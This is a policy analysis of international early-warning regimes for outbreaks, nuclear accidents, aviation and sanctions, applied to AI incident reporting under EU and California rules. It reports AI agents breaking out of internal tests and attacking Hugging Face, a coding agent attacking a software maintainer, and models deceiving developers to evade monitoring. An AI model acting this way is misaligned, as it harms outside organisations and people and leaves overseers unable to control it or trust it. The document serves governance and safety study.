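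Early writers on AI safety, especially Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, expected the situation to go quickly from seeming fine to being lost. *Preparing for a warning shot* considers this less convincing than it used to be, because developers keep changing their models' weights, the models are much better at some tasks than others, and progress towards superintelligence may be slow or may stall. A system could, for example, be good enough at hacking to do damage but too poor at long-term planning to avoid getting caught.

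The breaches of 2026 support this second view, since AI agents broke into real organisations while people could still trace and contain them. But the breaches do not show how much time remains. Two years' warning would be too little for a treaty that took three years to negotiate, but it might be enough for governments to use emergency powers they already had.

### What officials do in simulated crises

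Researchers can watch how people respond to an imaginary AI disaster. RAND alone has run 52 two-hour sessions covering nine crisis scenarios, according to Girven, who works on the exercises. Players have spent a combined 1,400 hours or more in these sessions.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four two-hour games in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and the rest were analysts. In the game, they first learned that a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and that nobody knew who was responsible. One game week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack.

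Before they knew the cause, the participants found that the best response depended on whom they blamed.

| Suspected attacker | Response that participants favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and prepare to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as around Taiwan | Enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desirable partner |
| Uncontrolled AI agents | Lock down networks quickly to stop the agents from spreading | Essential partner |

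The United States could hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it at the same time. If officials guessed wrongly about who was responsible in the first few days, they could turn an AI accident into a confrontation and lose the partner they most needed. Participants also identified some measures that would help whatever the cause, such as protecting critical infrastructure and isolating suspect data centres.

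Once participants in all four sessions knew that AI agents were to blame, they wanted to cooperate with other countries, including China, and thought an existing back channel would help. This somewhat supports the hopeful view. But the game gave them a definite answer after a week, when real investigators might still be arguing about the evidence.

Smith and colleagues drew seven main capabilities and five plans from the discussions, none of which would limit AI development. One plan was to keep AI research going during a cyberattack, because some participants in every session thought they would need AI to defend against it. This fits the doubters' prediction about backlash. However, the participants were managing an emergency, and governments usually write new laws afterward.

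Exercises about an AI-generated virus had a similar result. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten sessions with 119 officials, analysts and other experts. In the scenario, the virus escaped by accident and caused a pandemic. The participants' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. A central question was whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them.

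In table-top exercises, European officials spent time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding, because they had no agreed threshold for one. Shamir, van Soest and colleagues ran one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France, and reported the results in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (2026). In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used a fictional model called FlowGPT for cyberattacks.

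The officials' government had funded FlowGPT's developer, so acting against the company meant admitting a failure. They also had to rely on the company's account of the risks. They found international negotiations too slow to help during the crisis, and they discussed whether to share intelligence only with trusted allies or more widely, including with possible adversaries. But they saw the crisis as a chance to get money and political support for lasting preparations.

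A longer series of games gives more reason to worry about rivalry. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games of Intelligence Rising, in which players represent governments and AI companies over several years of imagined AI progress. The three lead facilitators ran almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. In their experience, governments usually reacted slowly, and players often deceived one another even after agreeing to slow down. Races often ended with the losing side using military force to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful AI. Unexpected crises could change the course of a game dramatically, though not always for the better.

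These exercises show what officials might find difficult, but their results are not forecasts. The designers chose the scenarios, and the lessons from Intelligence Rising come from the recollections of people who created the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks. The exercises also can't show whether a disaster makes officials more willing to cooperate, because none appears to have compared groups that experienced a disaster with similar groups that received only a warning.

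### Is it defensible to hope for a small disaster?

Some people in AI safety say they hope for a warning shot, because a small disaster might prevent a much larger one. Others find this callous. Suppose an accident killed 1,000 people but lowered by one percentage point the chance of a later accident that would kill 10 million. On average, that reduction would save 100,000 lives. But if the first accident were just as likely to raise the chance by a point, for example by speeding up an AI race, it would on average save nobody and still kill 1,000 people. It would save more lives than it took, on average, if it were even slightly more likely to lower the chance than to raise it, but nobody can estimate those odds that precisely.

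Researchers who hope for a small accident because they think it would be useful might also put less effort into preventing one, and the public would have good reason to distrust a movement that seemed to want victims. It is easier to defend hoping that companies will disclose near misses and that governments will take them seriously, because that doesn't require anyone to die.

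## Which international arrangements act on early warnings, and do they work?

Governments must already report some outbreaks, nuclear accidents and aircraft near misses before anyone knows how much harm will follow. They also arranged for sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme to return unless the UN Security Council voted to stop them. None of these arrangements requires a catastrophe first, but how early they have worked has depended largely on who decides that a warning is serious and what happens to the country that gives it.

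### Which outbreaks countries must report

The International Health Regulations bind 196 countries, according to WHO. The current rules, set out in WHO's *Notification to States Parties of amendments to the International Health Regulations (2005)* (2024), require a country to report even one case of smallpox, SARS, polio from a wild virus or a new type of human influenza. For cholera, Ebola, yellow fever and several other diseases, and for any other event that might concern other countries, health officials have to answer four questions:

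- Is the public health impact serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk of international restrictions on travel or trade?

If the answer to any two is yes, the country must notify WHO within 24 hours of making the assessment.

Governments may have to report an event before anyone has died or fallen ill. The regulations define an event to include an occurrence that creates a potential for disease, so a laboratory's loss of a dangerous virus might trigger the duty before anyone was infected. Foreign attention can also count under the guidance on the fourth question, which covers requests for information from foreign officials or international media. A mild but unusual outbreak could therefore become reportable because reporters abroad were asking about it. The same question makes the fear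 of travel bans a legal ground for reporting, though that fear is also a government's best reason to keep quiet.

The 24-hour deadline is weaker than it sounds because it starts only when officials finish their assessment. A ministry that is still assessing an outbreak after a week has not missed it. Countries must build the capacity to assess urgent reports within 48 hours, but they have no deadline for assessing each event. In the talks on amending the regulations, India, New Zealand and the United States proposed a 48-hour limit on assessments, and Russia and Malaysia proposed a similar one, according to WHO (2023). The final text does not include such a limit.

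WHO can also act on reports from other sources. It must first ask the government concerned to verify them, and the government has 24 hours to reply. In the case of COVID-19, WHO's office in China found a public statement by Wuhan's health commission about a cluster of pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019. WHO asked the Chinese government for information on 1 January and received it on 3 January.

### How long the declarations took

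WHO's director-general makes the final decision on whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern", after consulting first the country where it is happening and then an emergency committee of outside experts. The country can present its views but cannot postpone the committee's meeting.

| Outbreak | WHO learned of it | WHO declared an emergency | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
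| H1N1 influenza | 18 April 2009 | 25 April 2009 | 7 |
| Ebola in West Africa | 23 March 2014 | 8 August 2014 | 138 |
| COVID-19 | 31 December 2019 | 30 January 2020 | 30 |
| Mpox | 7 May 2022 | 23 July 2022 | 77 |

By the time WHO declared the Ebola emergency, the disease had killed almost 1,000 people. Médecins Sans Frontières, a medical charity working in the region, had said in June that the epidemic was out of control. The Associated Press later obtained internal emails in which WHO officials worried that a declaration could anger the affected countries, damage their economies and interfere with the pilgrimage to Mecca. WHO denied that politics had caused the delay. The H1N1 pandemic likely also influenced WHO, because it had turned out milder than many feared and critics had accused WHO of exaggerating the danger.

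WHO's emergency committee on COVID-19 met on 22 and 23 January 2020 and split over whether to recommend declaring an emergency. Some members thought there were too few cases outside China. The committee complained that it could only recommend declaring an emergency or not declaring one, and asked WHO to consider an intermediate level of alert. A week later, when 18 countries outside China had cases, it recommended declaring an emergency. An independent panel that reviewed the response in 2021 concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency at the first meeting.

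The same panel found that many governments then spent February waiting to see what would happen. The regulations required little else of them. The director-general must issue recommendations after a declaration, but the regulations define these as "non-binding advice". Governments lost about a month after the actual declaration, while an earlier one would have gained a week at most.

The director-general of the World Health Organization can declare an emergency even if most of the committee's members oppose it. Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus did so over mpox in July 2022.

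### What the 2024 amendments changed

The amendments created a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". The director-general can declare one when a disease has spread widely, or is at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and disrupt societies, and requires a rapid joint response. Because a high risk is enough, WHO can declare one before hospitals fill up. But nearly all the duties that follow also apply to an ordinary international emergency, so the new level mostly just gives governments a stronger warning. In 2020 the emergency committee had asked for a level below the existing one, which would have allowed earlier warnings, but the amendments did not create it.

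Some smaller changes could lead to earlier warnings. The decision instrument now mentions clusters of severe respiratory disease with an unknown cause, which is what doctors saw in Wuhan. If a government refuses WHO's help and the risk is great enough, WHO "should" now share what it knows with other countries; previously the wording was "may". WHO must also work to remove barriers to vaccines and other health products in an emergency, which could give poorer countries more to gain from reporting. A new committee of all the parties will oversee how countries apply the regulations, but it has to be "non-punitive", so it cannot penalise a country that hides an outbreak. The United States rejected the amendments in July 2025.

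### Who has to warn whom about a nuclear accident

The nuclear warning convention, adopted after Chernobyl, relies on the country responsible for the facility to give the warning and has no equivalent of WHO's director-general. The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (Centre for International Law, 1986) requires that country to tell the IAEA and the countries that may be affected "forthwith" after a release that could matter to another country's safety. It must report the time, place and nature of the accident.

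It must then promptly supply what it knows about the cause, the amount and height of the release, the weather, radiation measurements and any measures to protect the public, and keep updating it. The agency passes the warning to other governments. Every country must have a contact point available at all times so that someone is there to receive a warning.

The convention does not define how much radiation would matter to another country, and the agency cannot rule that a country should have reported an accident. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive metal, in amounts too small to threaten health there. No government reported an accident. Scientists traced the cloud to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear reprocessing plant, but Russia denied that the plant was the source. Even if it was, Russia could have argued that it had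 no duty to report the release because the release did not matter to any other country's safety.

The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident covers "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face includes the reactor in a naval submarine. Its list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. The IAEA describes reporting as mandatory for accidents involving anything on the list and voluntary for other nuclear accidents. In 1986 the five recognised nuclear powers said they would voluntarily report accidents with weapons.

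The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident leaves much to the judgement of the government concerned, as an explosion at a Russian naval test site in August 2019 shows. The explosion killed at least five people and briefly raised radiation levels in a nearby city. Russia said its specialists had been testing an engine with a radioactive power source, while American officials believed they had been recovering a nuclear-powered missile. The convention would cover a missile's reactor but probably not a radioactive battery in a missile, because it covers such batteries only in space objects. Russia had most of the evidence needed to tell which device was involved, and it also decided whether the release could affect its neighbours.

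The international system for reporting nuclear accidents works better when a government wants to use it. Japan told the International Atomic Energy Agency about the emergency at Fukushima on the day of the earthquake in March 2011. But the agency mostly had to pass on what Japanese officials told it, and for days those officials did not fully understand the state of the reactors.

### Why airlines and pilots report near misses

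The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the rules for investigating air accidents in Annex 13 to the 1944 Chicago Convention. The country where an accident happens must investigate it and notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and where its operator is based. Each of these countries can send a representative to the investigation. For all but the smallest aircraft, the same duty applies to a "serious incident", which ICAO defines as one with a high probability of an accident. Examples include two aircraft having to swerve to avoid each other, or a pilot declaring an emergency because the fuel is running out.

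Under Annex 13, investigations are meant only to prevent future accidents, not to assign blame or liability. Investigators must also protect cockpit recordings and witnesses' statements from most other uses. A pilot who admits a mistake to investigators is therefore less likely to have the admission used in court, although prosecutors in some countries still open their own cases.

A missed warning in the United States shows why it matters to protect people who report mistakes. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a hill, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same landing instructions and narrowly missed the same hill. United had warned its own pilots but had no good way to warn other airlines. In 1976 the aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting system and had NASA run it, so that pilots would not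 have to report their mistakes to the body that could punish them. The regulator normally imposes no penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days.

A good reporting system still doesn't guarantee a response. On 28 October 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX made the plane's software push its nose down repeatedly. The crew regained control and landed in Jakarta, but their written report left out important details, including that a stall warning had stayed on for most of the flight. The plane took off again the next morning with a different crew, and the same fault led to a crash that killed 189 people.

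Within weeks of the first crash, investigators and Boeing had identified the software's role. Regulators issued new instructions to pilots but let the aircraft keep flying until a second crash, in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed another 157 people. Countries then grounded it one after another over three days. Annex 13 had required an investigation of the first crash, but it left each regulator to decide whether to ground the plane.

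### How sanctions on Iran could return without a vote for them

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States and its European allies feared that if Iran broke the agreement, Russia or China would veto new sanctions. The UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231* (2015) dealt with this by changing what the Council would vote on:

1. A country in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed was "significant non-performance".
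2. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution that would keep the sanctions lifted. If no member proposed one within ten days, the Council's president had to.
3. If the Council did not adopt that resolution, the old sanctions returned at midnight after the thirtieth day.

This procedure, known as snapback, reversed the veto's usual effect by letting one permanent member restore sanctions that the other 14 members wanted to keep lifted. The country that complained could stop the process by declaring the problem solved. The procedure expired on 18 October 2025, ten years after the deal was adopted.

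The first attempt to use snapback failed. The United States left the deal in 2018 but tried to restore the sanctions in August 2020. In a legal argument circulated by the UN Security Council (2020), it said that it had left only a non-binding political arrangement and that the resolution still gave it a fixed right to start the procedure. Most Council members rejected this argument, and successive Council presidents took no action. The US Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that the resolution lists the United States as a participant but does not say what happens if a participant stops carrying out the deal.

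France, Germany and Britain triggered the snapback procedure against Iran on 28 August 2025. The Security Council failed to adopt resolutions to preserve the sanctions relief, and the sanctions returned on 27 September, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions*. The procedure did not require proof that Iran had built a bomb, and Russia and China could not stop it.

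However, the procedure was automatic only once somebody had started it. The three governments had formally accused Iran of breaking the deal in January 2020, more than five and a half years before they started it. They hoped diplomacy would work and knew that restoring sanctions might end diplomacy, since Iran had warned in 2015 that it would treat their return as grounds to stop keeping its side of the deal. The expiry date probably did a lot to end the delay. The process took 30 days and the power to use it expired on 18 October, so the governments had to act by about 18 September or lose that power for good.

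Russia had already prepared its objections. In *Letter dated 11 August 2025 from the Chargé d’affaires a.i*, Polyanskiy (2025) argued that the three governments had to exhaust the deal's own dispute procedure before going to the Council, and that they had forfeited their right to complain by keeping sanctions they had promised to lift in October 2023. He also pointed out that the deal did not explain how a dispute began or which days counted towards its deadlines. The three governments insisted they had acted lawfully.

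The disagreement has continued since the sanctions returned. Russia and China say all UN measures ended in October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that the committee meant to oversee the sanctions has no chair and cannot work, and that the two countries rejected all eight experts UN officials proposed for a monitoring panel. On 17 September 2026 they vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate, although 11 of the 15 Security Council members voted for it. The veto ended independent monitoring of the sanctions, according to Nichols's *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (2026).

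Under Resolution 2231, a veto could not stop sanctions on Iran from returning, but it could still block the decisions needed to enforce them. France is considering other ways to monitor the sanctions, including a team of willing governments like the one that replaced the UN's panel on North Korea, according to Siasat's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026). The sanctions also have not restored access for inspectors, who have been unable to verify Iran's stockpile of enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025.

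### What South Africa's honesty cost

On 24 November 2021, South Africa told WHO about a new variant of the COVID-19 virus, which WHO named Omicron two days later. Scientists in Botswana had also found it. Britain announced a ban on flights from six southern African countries on 25 November, and the European Union and the United States soon announced their own restrictions. South Africa's foreign ministry called the bans "akin to punishing South Africa for its advanced genomic sequencing".

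Dutch scientists then found Omicron in samples taken on 19 and 23 November, so it had been in Europe before South Africa reported it. The countries that were first to find it suffered the bans, partly because they had looked harder. Britain lifted its ban in mid-December and the United States at the end of the month, when each already had many cases at home.

The health regulations offered southern Africa little protection. They let countries impose stricter measures than WHO recommends, provided no reasonable alternative would protect health equally well while restricting travel less. A government that bans travellers must explain its reasons to WHO, which can ask it to reconsider but cannot overrule it. The 2024 amendments let an affected country request consultations through the director-general. These might shorten a ban but would not compensate the country for lost tourism.

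Suppose the next country to find a variant would face bans costing $100 million if it reported the discovery. If it stayed silent, there would be a 40% chance that scientists elsewhere would trace the variant to it, and it would then face the same bans and lose another $50 million through lost trust. Silence would therefore cost $60 million on average, less than reporting. A government that cared only about this money would stay silent unless the chance of discovery were above two-thirds. Paying $50 million in compensation to countries that report promptly would also make reporting cheaper than silence. Real governments have other reasons to report, such as protecting their own people, and South Africa reported its variant despite the risk of bans.

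The health regulations give a country that reports an outbreak one protection, which is that WHO generally keeps the notification from other governments until it has declared an emergency, confirmed international spread or found that control measures are likely to fail. The delay gives that country some time before others impose bans, but it also leaves its neighbours less time to prepare.

### Which features brought action forward

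| Arrangement | Trigger | Who decides | What follows automatically | Possible cost of honest reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health regulations | A listed disease, or two "yes" answers | The country decides whether to report, and WHO's director-general whether to declare an emergency | Non-binding recommendations | Travel and trade bans |
| Nuclear warning convention | A release that could matter to another country's safety | The country responsible for the facility | The IAEA passes on the warning | Public alarm and lost food exports |
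| Aviation investigations | An accident, or an incident that nearly became one | Authorities where it happened | An investigation | Usually small for the pilot or airline |
| Snapback on Iran | A complaint of significant non-performance | Any country in the deal | Sanctions, unless the Council votes to keep them lifted | Sanctions, if Iran revealed a violation |

These arrangements seem to have worked best when someone other than the responsible government could raise the alarm. WHO could question China about Wuhan without waiting for a notification, and three European governments could act against Iran without Russian or Chinese consent. The nuclear convention has no such provision, and nobody has officially explained the ruthenium cloud of 2017.

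Written triggers have not reliably led to early action. WHO used the same definition of an emergency for H1N1 and Ebola, but took 7 days to declare one for H1N1 and 138 for Ebola. A definition can allow officials to act before the harm is great, but they can still wait if acting would be costly or embarrassing. Iran's case suggests that expiry dates and default outcomes put more pressure on them, though one case cannot show how often this would work.

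Automatic penalties discourage honest reporting. Sanctions that nobody can veto are a strong threat, but they give the accused government more reason to hide evidence. People in aviation report near misses because a report automatically leads only to an investigation. This means regulators can have the facts and still not act, as happened between the two 737 MAX crashes. An arrangement could use both methods by responding to prompt reports with help and an investigation and reserving penalties for concealment, though none of the four fully does this.

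These arrangements also give mixed evidence on whether states need a disaster before they act jointly. All of them can begin a response before serious harm occurs, which counts against the claim that states always need one. But the nuclear convention and the health regulations took their current form largely because of Chernobyl and SARS. The Iran procedure is the clearest exception, because governments wrote it to deal with a weapon Iran had not built.

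## Could responses to AI incidents be designed to start earlier?

Treaties require governments to warn one another about outbreaks and nuclear accidents, but no treaty requires this for AI incidents. For states to respond jointly, someone has to detect the problem, the company has to report it, officials have to tell other governments, and those governments have to choose a response and carry it out. Some AI companies now have to report incidents to officials in Europe and California, but mostly only after someone has been harmed. These laws also don't require officials to warn a rival power such as China.

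### Who notices first

Developers can often see a danger first but, as Gomez and colleagues point out, have the least reason to report it. A company may see that its model helped a user design a weapon but not learn what the user did next. Police or doctors may later see the harm without knowing that a model contributed to it.

The European Union has tried to make companies monitor for AI incidents more closely. Developers of the most advanced general-purpose models can follow its voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. In the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the code, signatories accept that they have to keep records before an incident, because the evidence may otherwise be lost by the time they learn of it. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), they must also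 follow news reports, research papers and incident databases, and let users and outsiders report problems.

These commitments matter because reporting deadlines usually start when a company learns of an incident, so they may never start for a company that doesn't look for incidents. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 11 July 2026, but OpenAI did not connect them to the attack until 20 July. A 15-day limit, such as California's, would have let OpenAI wait until 4 August to report the incident, 24 days after the attack began.

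People outside AI companies can sometimes raise the alarm. Chatham House suggests that independent groups could watch for unusual behaviour in AI models through their public interfaces, much as financial regulators monitor trading before they inspect a firm's internal practices. This would not have revealed what was happening in the companies' internal tests, where the breaches of 2026 began. Employees might have known, and California protects those who manage such risks if they report them to the state's attorney general or a federal authority. The experts who chaired the drafting of the European chapter asked for a dedicated whistleblower channel because they thought existing protections were too limited.

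### What companies have to report

*Article 73* of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems on the EU market, such as some that employers use in hiring. A company must report a serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened as soon as it finds a probable link to its system, and no later than 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a violation that affects people in several countries or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. It must also notify the European Commission immediately, even if it has taken no action.

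The Act defines serious incidents by their results, such as death, serious harm to health, and serious damage to property or the environment. Gomez and colleagues conclude that harm must already have happened for an incident to qualify, with a partial exception for violations of fundamental rights. But the causal link can be indirect. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, *Bozza di linee guida Commissione UE 23 settembre 2025* (2025), a malfunction counts as a cause if the harm would probably not have happened without it. The Act required the Commission to issue this guidance by 2 August 2025. Because the EU has since postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until at least December 2027, Article 73 may have little practical effect before then.

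General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, have separate rules. According to *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act, developers should report a serious incident "without undue delay" if it was caused by the development or use of a model that may pose systemic risks. The word "development" could cover accidents during internal tests, which Article 73 does not cover. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Code of Practice gives developers two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The five-day limit also applies to the theft of model weights, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* by the law firm act legal. This suggests that the theft is reportable even before anyone has misused the weights.

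The European Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The attack on Hugging Face had ended almost three weeks earlier.

The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) applies to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

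- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury.
- Harm results from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

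Only the last of these can apply before anyone is harmed, and it excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. If a thief copied a model's weights, the developer would have to tell the state only if the theft led to an injury. Gomez and colleagues say that property damage would also make the theft reportable, but that wording comes from the law's whistleblower protections, so the reporting duty is narrower than they suggest.

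Companies must report these incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Only companies with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for failing to report, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue.

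| Rules | Can a duty to report begin before harm? | Time limit | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Mostly not | 2 to 15 days | National authorities, which tell the European Commission |
| EU Code of Practice, most advanced models | Apparently yes, for stolen weights | 2 to 15 days | The Commission's AI Office and national authorities |
| California's SB 53 | Yes, if a model deceives its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | The state, or another suitable authority in an emergency |
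| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Probably as in California, since the text is nearly identical | 72 hours | The state |

The United States had no comprehensive federal law on AI when Zhang and colleagues reviewed the rules, and the executive order of June 2026 was about access to models before release. SB 53 allows for a federal system by letting California accept reports made under an equally strict federal rule.

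China requires some providers of public generative AI services to pass a security assessment before release, and its rules provide for incident reporting. In September 2025, a national standards committee, TC260, issued more detailed but non-binding guidelines for emergencies, which set out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing measures mainly address harmful content and ordinary security problems rather than catastrophes.

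California exempts incident reports from its public records law. State officials may but don't have to send them to the federal government, after considering trade secrets and national security. Confidentiality may make companies more candid, but a foreign government whose hospitals use the model involved could get no warning. The chairs of the European drafting group only recommended that the AI Office share what it learns from companies more actively with other jurisdictions.

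### Which incidents should other countries hear about?

Gomez and colleagues designed a set of eight criteria for deciding when an incident needs an international response. They drew on existing AI laws and on rules for health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety. An assessor works through these questions:

1. Was AI a cause, and how certain is this?
2. Do existing rules exclude this kind of case, as they often do for military uses?
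3. Did a model help someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, did someone steal model weights, or did the developer lose control?
4. Does the incident share a root cause with other recent incidents, so that assessors should consider them together?
5. Has a recognised kind of harm occurred, and has it reached level 4 (severe) or level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Does containing the incident require international coordination?
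7. Does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Has a narrowly averted incident revealed a way of failing that affects other systems or countries?

A "yes" to the third question leads directly to escalation, even if no one has been harmed. Severe harm that crosses borders also leads to escalation. A near miss that reveals a wider weakness leads to an alert, which means sharing information or offering help. Assessors discard cases where AI had no established role, cases that existing rules exclude, and cases that meet none of the later conditions.

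Gomez and colleagues then applied the criteria to ten incidents.

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate (5) | A state-backed spying campaign that used Claude, Grok's sexualised images, psychological harm among chatbot users, AI-generated propaganda funded by Russian military intelligence, and a network of websites that planted Russian disinformation in AI training data |
| Alert (2) | The exposed database on a platform for AI agents, and a coding agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work |
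| Discard (3) | An alleged plot to use the poison ricin, the Israeli military's use of AI to find targets, and OpenAI's alleged failure to warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting |

The criteria worked best for sudden events in which AI clearly played a part, such as the spying campaign. Grok's images and the psychological harm passed the severity test only because assessors looked at many small harms together. Even then, neither case reached level 4 in any category of harm when Gomez and colleagues used the scale's numerical descriptions. Both reached level 3 in several categories, but the framework has no rule for adding these up, so a stricter assessor might not have escalated either case.

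The same team wrote the criteria, chose the incidents and judged the results without an independent list of correct answers, so the test is better evidence of where current rules fail than of how reliable the new criteria would be.

### Why current rules miss incidents

Gomez and colleagues identify four features of current rules that cause officials to miss incidents. The most obvious is the requirement to wait for confirmed harm. They would drop this requirement when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and nobody can see both the danger and its results. A model that helps someone build a biological weapon meets all three conditions.

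Rules also tend to assess each incident separately. Suppose the same fault in a model causes 30 accidents in a year, each costing $40 million. The total damage is $1.2 billion, but no single accident comes near California's $1 billion threshold. EU rules already require banks and other financial companies to count computer failures together when they have the same root cause.

Some legal thresholds are too vague for a company to test. For example, a developer cannot easily build a monitor that detects an "infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". California's figures are clear but so high that they exclude many serious accidents. The EU's financial rules offer a middle option, with thresholds such as 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or losses above €100,000.

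Most reporting laws are also written for incidents with a beginning and an end, so they miss ongoing conditions such as the possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users. An alert triggered by the presence of such users would never end. Gomez and colleagues suggest copying banks, which accept that some fraud will happen and respond when losses exceed a set limit. An increase from 0.07% to 0.09%, or about 140,000 more people, could then trigger a report. But companies define these problems differently and publish figures only occasionally, so regulators do not yet have a reliable baseline.

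### The criteria applied to the Hugging Face breach

Gomez and colleagues did not test the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, so the answers in the table are illustrative and not their findings. The table includes later criteria even where an earlier one would already have decided the outcome.

| Criterion | Answer for the breach | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI as a cause | Yes, once OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents on 20 July | Continue |
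| 2. Exclusions | No obvious one, since neither company was acting for the military | Continue |
| 3. Weapons, stolen weights or loss of control | Probably yes, because the agents attacked another company before OpenAI noticed | Escalate |
| 4. Shared root cause | Probably yes, since Anthropic's tests had also failed to keep models away from real systems | Assess together |
| 5. Harm and severity | Unauthorised access, but no known harm at level 4 | Not severe enough |
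| 6. International containment | Probably not, because OpenAI could stop its own agents | No escalation |
| 7. Permanent damage abroad | None known | No escalation |
| 8. Near miss | Yes, because other developers run similar tests | Alert |

The result depends mainly on what "loss of developer control" means. If control means knowing what agents are doing and being able to stop them in time, OpenAI lost it on 11 July. If control only requires being able to switch the agents off after finding out, the breach leads only to an alert. Gomez and colleagues assigned only an alert to the case of a coding agent that attacked a software maintainer, so they evidently did not treat every unwanted action by an agent as a loss of control.

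The answers also depend on when the assessment is made. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, four days before OpenAI identified the cause. An assessor who was not yet sure that AI was involved might have discarded the case, as Gomez and colleagues did with the ricin plot. Anthropic did not disclose its own breaches until 30 July, so an assessor would probably have missed the pattern in the fourth row before then. To catch such a pattern early, somebody has to receive reports from several companies.

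Existing laws give a less certain result. If the breach counted as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report it. Under California's law, OpenAI might not have had to report it. There are no known deaths or injuries, so the law would have required a report only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls, and if this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

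Even a clear decision to escalate would not have obliged any government to act. Under the criteria, "escalate" means an incident needs international coordination, but someone still has to decide what other countries should do.

### Who would decide, and what would be automatic

Researchers have suggested several ways to prepare that decision. The proposals differ in how much they leave to officials and in what they offer a rival government.

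| Approach | Who decides | What is automatic | Why a rival power might take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| National incident agency | The company decides whether an event counts, and the agency decides how to respond | A report within 24 hours | It could set up its own agency without trusting anyone |
| Plans filed in advance | Each company or government writes its own plan | Loss of a deposit if a company ignores its own trigger | To learn how others would react |
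| China's emergency system | Chinese authorities and companies | Little, because the AI guidelines are not binding | It protects China whatever others do |
| Ready-drafted agreements | Governments, during a crisis | Agreed procedures, once an event crosses a "red line" | To influence the text before a crisis |
| Technical crisis teams | Experts with a mandate from their governments | Contact between the teams | To get evidence and help quickly |
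| Circuit breakers | Engineers and regulators, who set limits beforehand | A pause when a system exceeds a limit | To prevent accidents at home |

### A national incident agency

Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes requiring companies to write a "national security case" before releasing an advanced model in the United States. The case would be a structured argument, supported by test results, that the model does not pose an unacceptable risk, for example of a major cyberattack. Any event that weakens a claim in the case would count as an incident. Suppose a company has claimed that its model cannot help an amateur attack important infrastructure, and then finds someone using it to plan an attack on an electricity substation. The company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, even if the power supply was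 not disrupted.

The agency could coordinate the emergency response and examine the model to find the cause. It could then order every relevant developer to improve its safeguards. American nuclear regulators already require reports of this kind. In 2024 a power company in Connecticut had to report that a backup barrier against radiation had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested that the reactor would melt down.

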